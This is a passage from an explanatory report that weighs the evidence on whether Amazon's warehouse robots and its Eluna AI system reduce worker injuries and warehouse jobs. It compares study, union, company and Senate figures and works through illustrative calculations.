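Whether an injury counts as severe also depends partly on the employer. Under the study's definition, a sprained wrist is severe if the worker stays home but non-severe if a manager finds them a desk job for two weeks. Robotic warehouses might have more light work to offer, which could explain some of the shift but probably not all of it. Moving 40 injuries from severe to non-severe in the table would raise the non-severe count from 100 to 140, which still leaves 37 to explain.

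The age of the study's data matters most when applying its findings to Blue Jay. Amazon began testing Robin, the first arm it developed entirely itself, only in 2021, according to Infobae's *Amazon superó el millón de robots en sus depósitos* (2026). The robots in the study's records were therefore mainly wheeled robots, which reduce walking but leave the reaching to people. An arm that stows and picks items does the reaching, so its effect on strains could be quite different.

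### Earlier comparisons of robotic and conventional sites

The Strategic Organizing Center reached a harsher conclusion in reports from 2021 and 2022, using data from 2017 to 2020. According to OnLabor, it found 7.9 serious injuries per 100 workers at Amazon's robotic sites in 2019, 54% more than at non-robotic sites. Reveal also found higher injury rates at robotic warehouses in each of four years, according to the AI Incident Database.

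These findings are compatible with a 40% fall in severe injuries because the terms differ. The coalition counts an injury as "serious" if it leads to missed work or lighter duties, so its figure includes many injuries that Burtch and colleagues called non-severe. A robotic warehouse can therefore have fewer injuries that keep people at home but more "serious" ones. In the table above, if every non-severe injury led to lighter duties, the robotic warehouse would have 40% fewer severe injuries and 18.5% more serious ones.

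The coalition also surveyed nearly 1,000 Amazon employees online in February 2021. Respondents said robots had sped up the work, according to IT之家's *亚马逊“机器人员工”数量突破 100 万台，人类员工数量超 150 万人*. An online survey by a union group may attract people with complaints, but the answers fit the posts that the ILR Review researchers read.

Amazon's own comparison is harder to reconcile with the study. The company told GeekWire that in 2022 its robotic sites had 15% fewer recordable injuries per worker than its other sites, and 18% fewer that led to lost time. Recordable injuries include most non-severe injuries, which the study found to be much more common with robots. The robotic sites may have become safer since 2019, or Amazon may have grouped its buildings differently from the study. Amazon did not say how many buildings were in each group. Outsiders cannot tell which explanation is right without data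 for each site.

### The dispute over Amazon's safety record

A broader argument concerns Amazon's injury rate as a whole. Amazon reports that between 2019 and 2025 its worldwide rate of recordable injuries fell by 43% and its rate of lost-time injuries, those that make someone miss work, fell by 70%. The Strategic Organizing Center, looking at the United States from 2020 to 2024, found a fall of only about 9% in the overall rate. Its figures show why the two can differ so much:

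| Injuries per 100 full-time workers | Lost time | Lighter duties | Other | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 2.6 | 3.3 | 0.6 | 6.6 |
| 2021 | 2.4 | 4.5 | 0.9 | 7.9 |
| 2022 | 1.7 | 4.9 | 0.4 | 6.9 |
| 2023 | 1.4 | 4.8 | 0.4 | 6.5 |
| 2024 | 1.2 | 4.5 | 0.4 | 6.0 |

Lost-time injuries fell by more than half, consistent with Amazon's figures. Injuries leading to lighter duties rose by about a third over the same period, so the two combined barely changed. Amazon may have prevented many of the worst injuries while strains became more common, or it may have become better at finding light work for injured workers who would previously have stayed home. The second explanation would be good for some workers, but it wouldn't mean that fewer were injured.

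The measured change in injuries also depends on the starting year. In 2020 Amazon eased production pressure to make room for pandemic measures, and injuries dropped, according to internal documents that Senate investigators obtained. Later progress therefore looks small in a comparison that starts in 2020, while one that starts in 2021 would show a fall of almost a quarter by 2024. The coalition chose 2020 because it was the last full year before Amazon promised to halve its injury rate by 2025.

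Then there is the question of whom to compare Amazon with. The coalition found 5.9 serious injuries per 100 workers in Amazon's US warehouses in 2024, against 3.0 in everyone else's. Amazon prefers the official average for warehouse employers with more than 1,000 workers, on the grounds that its own buildings in this category average 1,400. Matching by size is reasonable, but the coalition calculated that Amazon itself accounts for 79% of employment in warehouses that large. If Amazon's rate were 6 and everyone else's 3, the average would be

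0.79 × 6 + 0.21 × 3 ≈ 5.4

Amazon would then look about 12% worse than average while being twice as dangerous as its competitors. A fairer benchmark would keep the size limit and exclude Amazon.

*The “Injury-Productivity Trade-off”* (2024), a report by the Senate HELP Committee's majority staff under Senator Bernie Sanders, found that Amazon's warehouses recorded over 30% more injuries than the industry average in 2023. It also found that Amazon's workers were nearly twice as likely to be injured as those at other companies' warehouses. The first gap is smaller because the industry average includes Amazon's own injuries, which raise it.

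Amazon called the report selective and outdated. It pointed out that its delivery operations, which it reports separately, had 6.3 recordable injuries per 100 workers in 2023, compared with an industry average of 9.7. This is a fair reply to the report's description of Amazon as uniquely dangerous, but it is little evidence about safety in warehouses, where Blue Jay was meant to work.

The two sides also disagree about whether Amazon records every injury. The committee wrote that on-site first aid staff delay referrals to outside doctors, which may keep some injuries out of the official count. Amazon denied this and said that an OSHA investigation had found only minor clerical errors. In a survey reported by Day (2023), 41% of Amazon warehouse workers said they had been injured on the job. That is far above the official annual rate, but the survey covered workers' whole time at Amazon and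 may have included injuries too minor to record.

The newest figures are Amazon's own for 2025. Recordable injuries fell by 16% in a year in US warehousing and by 19% in the delivery category, but the lost-time rate in US warehousing did not improve. Declines of this size would lower the coalition's 2024 total of 6.0 to about 5, still about 50% higher than the 3.3 that Amazon's promise implied. Some of the decline may also have little to do with Amazon, because injuries fell across US private industry in 2025 for the third year in a row, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Private industry nonfatal workplace injuries and illness down in 2025*.

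None of these company-wide numbers isolates the effect of robots. Amazon credits robots such as Robin, Cardinal and Proteus with reducing the lifting and pushing that cause musculoskeletal injuries (strains and sprains from heavy or repetitive work). But its rate of musculoskeletal injuries fell by 43% in six years, as did its worldwide rate for all recordable injuries. Musculoskeletal injuries still account for more than half of all recordable injuries. If robots were reducing physical strain in particular, these injuries should have fallen faster than others, unless a faster pace of work offset part of the gain.

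### Whether pace causes injuries

In 2020, Amazon staff on a project called Soteria studied two temporary pandemic policies: giving workers more time off and pausing discipline for those who were too slow. The team concluded that both policies lowered the risk of injury and asked Amazon to keep them, according to ABC News' *Senate report alleges Amazon rejected warehouse safety recommendations due to productivity concerns*. The company's leaders refused, partly because the policies might "negatively impact" productivity.

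A second project, Elderwand, estimated in 2021 that a picker could make 1,940 repetitive movements in a ten-hour shift before the risk of a lower-back injury increased, according to *Senate probe finds Amazon manipulated workplace injury data*, an article on the website of Senator Bernie Sanders's office. That is 194 movements an hour. If each item takes one movement, someone picking 400 items an hour would reach the limit in less than five hours. Amazon never enforced the limit, and workers told the committee that they regularly exceeded it.

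Amazon disputes the value of both projects. It says that its economists found Soteria's methods flawed and that it never used the results. It describes Elderwand as a trial of forced breaks that did not work. The Senate report also describes short breaks that had no effect on strain injuries. But these findings don't show whether a cap on repetitions would work, because a worker who takes a short break and then speeds up to meet the same target makes as many movements as before.

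Amazon's best evidence is a court case in which Washington state regulators accused it of knowingly exposing workers to dangerous strain. After six weeks of testimony, a judge threw out the citations and ruled that the state had not shown the pace of work to be hazardous. Amazon says the decision was upheld on appeal. The ruling is a serious setback for the claim that Amazon's pace is dangerous, but the state's failure to prove a hazard in one case does not show that the pace is safe.

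Amazon also argues that speed cannot be the cause of injuries, because its deliveries have become faster while injuries have fallen. It attributes the faster deliveries to shorter distances and fewer steps between supplier and customer. If so, delivery times show very little about how fast individual workers pick items. A package can arrive a day sooner because it came from a closer warehouse, even if the worker picked it no faster than before.

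The argument resumed on October 12, 2026, when Ars Technica published a feature on Amazon's robots. In the feature, Greenwood warned that robots working alongside people can "dictate the pace of work", IBTimes UK reported. Scott Dresser, who runs Amazon Robotics, said the company wants robots to take on the tasks with the greatest physical risk, according to Infobae. Amazon also objected that the Strategic Organizing Center's comparisons of robotic and conventional sites use old data, according to iProUP's *Amazon amplía su flota de robots y crecen las dudas*. Those comparisons do use old data, as does the ILR Review study. Amazon could address the objection by publishing recent injury rates for each type of warehouse.

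### What this means for Blue Jay and Eluna

A robot that takes over stowing can spare people a lot of reaching, but the benefit depends on what they do with the time. Suppose a worker handles 200 items an hour, 60 of them outside the power zone, and that an awkward item causes three times as much strain as an easy one. The hourly strain is

140 × 1 + 60 × 3 = 320 units

If a robot takes the 60 awkward items and nothing else changes, the strain falls to 140. If the worker goes back to 200 items an hour, all of them easy, the strain is 200, still a clear improvement. At 320 easy items an hour, the strain is the same as before the robot arrived, and at 400 it is higher.

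Amazon says it bases its targets on what each site's team achieves, adjusted for factors such as the season. A robot can therefore raise the target without anyone deciding to. When the robot takes over the awkward items, people work faster, and the target rises to match. Amazon would have to hold the target down deliberately to keep the whole safety benefit.

The example also assumes that the robot takes the awkward items. Vulcan is designed to do this, since Amazon uses it for shelves beyond comfortable reach. Blue Jay could handle about three quarters of item types, but Amazon did not say which ones it left to people. If the remaining quarter were mostly heavy, floppy or oddly shaped, the items left to people would be harder to handle than average. People might also have to pick up items the robot dropped on the floor, which is well outside the power zone.

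One remedy is job rotation, which George Mason University's account recommends along with realistic targets. Amazon wants Eluna to eventually help plan rotations. How much rotation helps depends on how strain builds up. If strain adds up by the hour, splitting a ten-hour job between two people spreads it without reducing the total. If it grows with the square of the hours, one person working all ten accumulates 100 units, while two people working five each accumulate 25 + 25 = 50 in total. The next task also has to use different muscles, since moving from picking to stowing may not rest a tired shoulder.

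Software that plans rotations to prevent backlogs would tend to keep the fastest picker picking all day, because moving that person would reduce output the most. Someone picking 300 items an hour would make 3,000 picks in a ten-hour shift. If the software had to apply Elderwand's limit of 1,940, it would move that person after about six and a half hours, even though output would fall.

The conflict between output and safety would be sharpest during the holidays, the season Amazon chose for Eluna's first trial. Amazon's US sites recorded 1,043 serious injuries in the week of Cyber Monday in 2024, the most of any week that year. Longer hours and extra staff explain part of such peaks, but Reveal found that in 2019 the injury rate was also highest in the weeks of Prime Day and Cyber Monday, when managers have the most reason to leave a fast picker in place.

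## Will robots and AI reduce the number of Amazon warehouse jobs?

Amazon's workforce is still growing, but much more slowly than the number of items it sells. Under internal plans that became public the day before Amazon announced Blue Jay and Eluna, its US workforce would stop growing. Amazon would mostly avoid creating new jobs, though some large warehouses would also end up with fewer workers than they have now.

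### The leaked plans

Karen Weise's New York Times investigation of October 21, 2025, *Amazon Plans to Replace More Than Half a Million Jobs with Robots*, drew on interviews and internal strategy documents. Amazon's automation team expected the company to avoid hiring more than 160,000 people in the United States by 2027, saving about 30 cents on each item it picks, packs and delivers. In 2024, executives had told the board they hoped to keep the US workforce from growing, even though they expected to sell twice as many products by 2033. That would eliminate the need for more than 600,000 hires. The word "replace" in the headline is a little misleading because most of these jobs do not exist yet.

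The robotics team's ultimate goal was to automate 75% of Amazon's operations. This is not the same as 75% of jobs, because some operations employ far more people than others and automated ones still need staff. The documents came from the team that builds warehouse robots, although Chain Store Age wrote of 75% of "corporate operations", which suggests office work. Blue Jay's 75% is a separate figure for the share of item types the robot could handle.

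The documents also suggested describing the plans with the term "advanced technology" instead of "automation" and "A.I.", and replacing "robot" with "cobot", which implies working alongside people. Amazon considered building an image as a "good corporate citizen" through parades and toy drives in places that might lose jobs. The company told the Times that it did not insist on avoiding any terms and that its community work was unrelated to automation. Its Blue Jay announcement openly referred to robots and AI.

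Amazon replied that the documents were incomplete, reflected the view of one group and did not represent its overall hiring strategy. It also pointed to its plan to hire 250,000 people for the 2025 holidays, but declined to say how many of those jobs would be permanent.

The first part of this reply is somewhat persuasive, because a robotics department that needs money from the board has a reason to forecast large savings. Robotics and Automation News (2025) mentions a second memo, obtained by Business Insider, that described Vulcan and other new robots as "critical to flattening Amazon's hiring curve over the next ten years". The robotics team's strategy plan used almost the same words, so the two documents may well come from the same people. But executives presented the hope of a flat workforce to the board, so the idea had spread well beyond one team. The holiday hiring is a weak counterargument,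 because a company can hire 250,000 people for one season and still avoid creating 160,000 jobs over several years.

The estimated saving is at least consistent with the number of jobs. Amazon puts average compensation, including benefits, at more than $30 an hour, or about $60,000 for a full-time year. Employing 160,000 fewer people would save about $9.6 billion a year, or 30 cents on each of 32 billion items. Amazon says it sold more than 30 billion items last year, although that total may include sales outside the United States.

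### How a company avoids hiring

The number of workers a warehouse network needs depends on how fast its volume grows compared with the output of each worker:

workers needed = current workers × (1 + growth in volume) ÷ (1 + growth in output per worker)

Suppose a network of 100,000 workers sees its volume grow by 50%:

| Growth in output per worker | Workers needed | Compared with today | Compared with no gain in output |
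|---|---|---|---|
| None | 150,000 | 50,000 more | – |
| 25% | 120,000 | 20,000 more | 30,000 fewer |
| 50% | 100,000 | No change | 50,000 fewer |
| 60% | 93,750 | 6,250 fewer | 56,250 fewer |

With a 25% gain, the network needs 30,000 fewer hires, but its workforce still grows and nobody loses a job. With a 60% gain, the workforce shrinks, but the company can avoid layoffs if at least 6,250 people leave on their own and it doesn't replace them.

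The figure of 600,000 avoided hires is half what proportional growth would imply. Amazon had almost 1.2 million US employees in 2025. If staff grew in proportion to sales, doubling sales would require about 2.4 million, so keeping the workforce flat would avoid 1.2 million hires. The lower figure implies that Amazon would have needed only about 1.8 million people even without the robots. Perhaps Amazon expected other gains in efficiency, or assumed that the number of office workers would not double. Any count of avoided hires depends on a guess of this kind, because nobody can observe how many people Amazon would have employed without automation.

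### Shreveport and Stone Mountain

According to the documents Weise saw, Amazon's Shreveport warehouse employed a quarter fewer people in 2024 than it would have without automation, and Amazon expected the reduction to reach about half in 2026. Doing the same work with a quarter fewer people raises output per person by a third, somewhat more than the 25% productivity gain Amazon estimated in public. Doing it with half as many people would double output per person.

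Amazon planned to copy the Shreveport design in about 40 buildings by the end of 2027. Shreveport had about 2,000 employees when the Times described it. If that was a quarter fewer than it would otherwise have needed, the full number was about 2,670, and halving that would avoid about 1,330 jobs. Across 40 buildings, that would be about 53,000 jobs, a third of the 160,000 in the forecast. The other two thirds would have to come from other sites and machines.

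Amazon may have planned for some of the reduction in warehouse jobs to come from its fastest delivery sites, where it was trying to create warehouses with hardly any people. Blue Jay was meant for Amazon's Same-Day sites, so its withdrawal probably set back that part of the plan.

Amazon's warehouse in Stone Mountain, near Atlanta, is an example of an existing site that would lose jobs. It had roughly 4,000 workers, and Amazon was refitting it with robots only five years after it opened. An internal analysis projected that it would then process 10% more items with as many as 1,200 fewer employees. At the old output per worker, that volume would require about 4,400 people, so the refit would eliminate the need for up to 400 new hires and 1,200 existing jobs. Output per worker would rise by up to 57%.

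Amazon did not plan layoffs there but expected the workforce to shrink as people left. According to the documents, the building would also rely more on temporary workers. Amazon said the final number could change and that some other buildings would have more employees after a refit.

Shrinking by attrition protects current employees and mostly hurts people looking for work, who aren't counted as having lost a job. Weise spoke to a 28-year-old man near Stone Mountain who had passed an initial screening for a job at Amazon but could not get a final appointment. He had seen no openings at the warehouse for five months, although he used a tool that refreshed the hiring page every ten seconds. One applicant's experience doesn't prove that the refit was the cause, but it fits a plan to leave vacancies unfilled.

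### Headcount since 2025

Amazon's total workforce has grown slowly since the forecast. EcommerceBytes gives the figures for 2024 and the first three quarters of 2025, and Amazon gives the year-end figure in its annual filing:

| End of | Employees worldwide |
|---|---|
| September 2024 | 1,551,000 |
| June 2025 | 1,546,000 |
| September 2025 | 1,578,000 |
| December 2025 | 1,576,000 |
| June 2026 | 1,595,000 |

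Amazon's workforce grew by 1.7% in the year to September 2025. The company sold 11% more units in the third quarter of 2025 than a year earlier, so units sold per employee rose by about 9%. Its executives hope to keep the workforce flat while doubling sales between 2024 and 2033, which would require output per worker to rise by 8% a year. Output per worker was already rising at that pace, but the workforce still grew because sales rose even faster.

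The number of hires Amazon avoided that year again depends on a guess about how fast its staff would otherwise have grown. If staff would have grown in proportion to units, the company avoided about 144,000 hires worldwide. If staff would have grown only half as fast as units, roughly the assumption behind the 600,000 figure, it avoided about 58,000. Robots don't account for all of these avoided hires either, because better placement of stock and handing work to contractors, who are not in the employee count, also raise the number of units per employee.

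The total also combines warehouse jobs with office jobs, which Amazon has been cutting. Amazon's *Notes to Consolidated Financial Statements* record about $2.7 billion in severance costs for 2025, mainly for planned job cuts, and the company made a small round of cuts in its retail division in October 2026. These layoffs are unrelated to warehouse robots, but they can hide growth in warehouse jobs. Between December 2025 and June 2026, the total rose by 19,000. If Amazon cut 10,000 office jobs in those months, the rest of its workforce grew by 29,000.

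Seasonal hiring is more closely tied to warehouse work. Amazon hired 250,000 people for each of the three holiday seasons before 2026, according to Financial Express' *Amazon expands seasonal hiring by 20%* (2026). One would expect hiring to stay flat while sales rise if machines were taking over some of the extra work. But for 2026 Amazon planned to hire more than 300,000 people, even though one outplacement firm expected seasonal hiring across logistics and warehousing to stay about flat.

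This increase makes a sudden collapse in warehouse work unlikely, but it doesn't show that the number of permanent jobs is rising, because hiring figures leave out the people who quit or lose their jobs. If 300,000 people joined and 320,000 left, the workforce would shrink by 20,000. Amazon may also be taking over work from other companies, since the delivery company UPS has been reducing the number of packages it carries for Amazon, according to The Straits Times' *Amazon to hire over 300,000 workers for holiday season* (2026).

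So far, the figures are consistent with Amazon avoiding hires, but they do not show its workforce shrinking. They are not enough to tell whether the forecast for 2027 was right, because the forecast covered only the United States and the figures are worldwide totals.

### Project Tetromino

Delivery stations, the last stop before a package reaches the customer, are far less automated than the large warehouses. According to GeekWire, workers there often still sort packages by hand, load them into bags and set them out for drivers. Amazon has been testing automated unloading, sorting and scanning at a center in Dortmund, Germany.

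In August 2026, Business Insider reported on Project Tetromino, an internal Amazon plan to fully automate delivery stations. The planned stations would process packages about 2.5 times as fast as the current design. Amazon would spend $103 million on a pilot site in 2028 and about $85 million on each of five more in 2029, followed by ten more in 2030 (Drecksler, 2026, *Amazon is developing fully automated last-mile delivery stations*).

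Part of the technology could come from Boxbot, a California startup. Its system moves packages from conveyors onto storage trays, then retrieves them in the order a vehicle needs them. Boxbot says this is up to ten times faster than by hand. Its chief executive would not discuss any particular customer.

Amazon said the document's financial projections and rollout schedule were inaccurate and did not reflect its current plans. It called the project an early-stage concept but did not deny that it was studying full automation. Blue Jay's quick withdrawal is another reason to doubt a schedule for 2028.

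Even if Amazon built all 16 sites, the direct effect on jobs would be small. Amazon said in 2025 that a new rural delivery station creates about 170 on-site jobs on average. If each automated station handled the packages of 2.5 such stations with no staff, the 16 would do the work of about 6,800 people. City stations may be larger, which would raise the number.

Amazon might go further if the pilot worked because replacing workers could save it money. At $60,000 per person per year, employing the 425 people that one automated station replaced would cost about $25.5 million a year. Amazon would recover the $85 million in a little over three years, or longer after paying for technicians, electricity and repairs.

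The project also complicates one of Amazon's best arguments. Udit Madan, who runs Amazon's worldwide operations, told the Times that the company has long used savings from automation to create jobs elsewhere, such as at new delivery depots in rural areas. Tetromino would automate this kind of depot.

### Technicians and apprentices

Amazon argues that robots also create better jobs. At Shreveport, more than 160 people worked as robotics technicians in 2025, earning at least $24.45 an hour, while ordinary hourly pay there started at $19.50. The difference is about 25%, or nearly $10,000 over a full-time year.

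The 160 technicians made up about 8% of Shreveport's employees. The first stage of automation avoided an estimated 670 jobs, or about four for each technician. That ratio assumes that every technician's job was new, but conventional warehouses need technicians too. Amazon has said that its advanced warehouses need 30% more people in reliability, maintenance and engineering. If that holds for Shreveport's technicians, a conventional building would have had about 123 of them, and only 37 of the jobs are additional. Automation would then have avoided about 18 jobs for each additional technician.

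This count leaves out the people who design and build the machines. The department that develops most of Amazon's robotics and automation has more than 3,000 corporate and engineering employees, and its new robot factories will need workers too. But few warehouse workers could go straight into an engineering job, and most would have to move house to take one.

Training is the usual answer to this problem. Between 2019 and late 2025, almost 5,000 people went through Amazon's apprenticeship in mechatronics, which combines mechanical, electrical and software skills. That is roughly 800 a year in a US workforce of almost 1.2 million. Madan said that the apprenticeship "can be a very successful path", and that may be true for those who get a place. To show this, Amazon would need to publish how many apprentices finished, how many became technicians and what they earned before and after.

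Training also cannot help people Amazon would have hired as pickers if it had not automated the work, although current pickers who become technicians gain from automation. Amazon's warehouse workers are about three times as likely to be Black as the typical American worker, so a fall in hiring could affect Black applicants particularly badly.

### Lower prices and growth

One reason for optimism is that Amazon's US workforce more than tripled between 2018 and 2025, while its robot fleet grew to a million machines. Robots raised each worker's output, but sales grew faster. Part of that growth came from the surge in online shopping during the pandemic, which is unlikely to happen again.

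Tye Brady of Amazon Robotics said at the launch that the real headline was about people rather than robots. He later told Fortune (2025) that a highly automated warehouse could employ "a thousand or more" people. He argued that more robots would let it process more orders, which would create more odd cases and errors for people to resolve, and that people would also be needed to maintain the robots.

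Whether this keeps the number of jobs up depends on how often the robots need help. Suppose 100 people handle 100,000 items a day, and robots then take over all but 5% of the items. If each of the remaining 5,000 items takes a person five times as long as before, together they take as much time as 25,000 ordinary items, which is work for 25 people. Not counting technicians, the building would need 100 people again only if it processed four times as many items. A thousand employees could also be far fewer than a building of that size would need without robots, so Brady's number does not contradict the leaked plans.

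Lower prices could bring growth across the whole company. If Amazon saves 30 cents on a $20 item and passes on the whole saving, the price falls by 1.5%. If customers buy 2% more for every 1% off the price, sales rise by 3%. If employment grew at the same rate, Amazon would add 36,000 jobs to its 1.2 million, less than a quarter of the 160,000 avoided hires. Lower prices alone would make up for all of those hires only if customers bought about 9% more for every 1% off. Faster delivery, which robots can also help provide, may attract more orders than a 30-cent discount.

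It is hard to tell from Amazon's results how much of any saving from automation reaches customers. Amazon says it saved more than 100 million US customers an average of over $1,000 each per year, but that figure includes free delivery, fuel discounts and cheaper prescriptions, and the company did not say how much of it came from automation. Operating income in its North American business rose from $4.8 billion in the third quarter of 2025 to $8.7 billion a year later, while sales rose only 6%.

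This comparison doesn't show that Amazon kept the savings as profit, because a $2.5 billion legal settlement made the 2025 figure unusually low. Adding back the settlement alone brings the 2025 profit to $7.3 billion. Amazon also recorded $1.8 billion of severance costs across the company in that quarter, and if most of that fell on the North American business, underlying profit rose little or not at all.

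Amazon's growth can also reduce jobs elsewhere. Its chief executive, Andy Jassy, said in October 2026 that wider selection and faster delivery were helping it gain retail market share. When customers switch to Amazon, the stores they leave may need fewer workers. If Amazon's warehouses need fewer workers per item than those stores do, total employment falls even though Amazon's workforce grows.

Daron Acemoglu, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in economics, told the Times that no other company has as strong an incentive to automate and that profitable methods would spread to other companies. If the plans worked, he said, Amazon would become "a net job destroyer, not a net job creator". Measured by its total workforce, Amazon had not become one by June 2026. Job losses would be more likely if its sales growth slowed, because a company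 whose output per worker rises by 9% a year needs sales to grow just as fast to keep the same number of workers.
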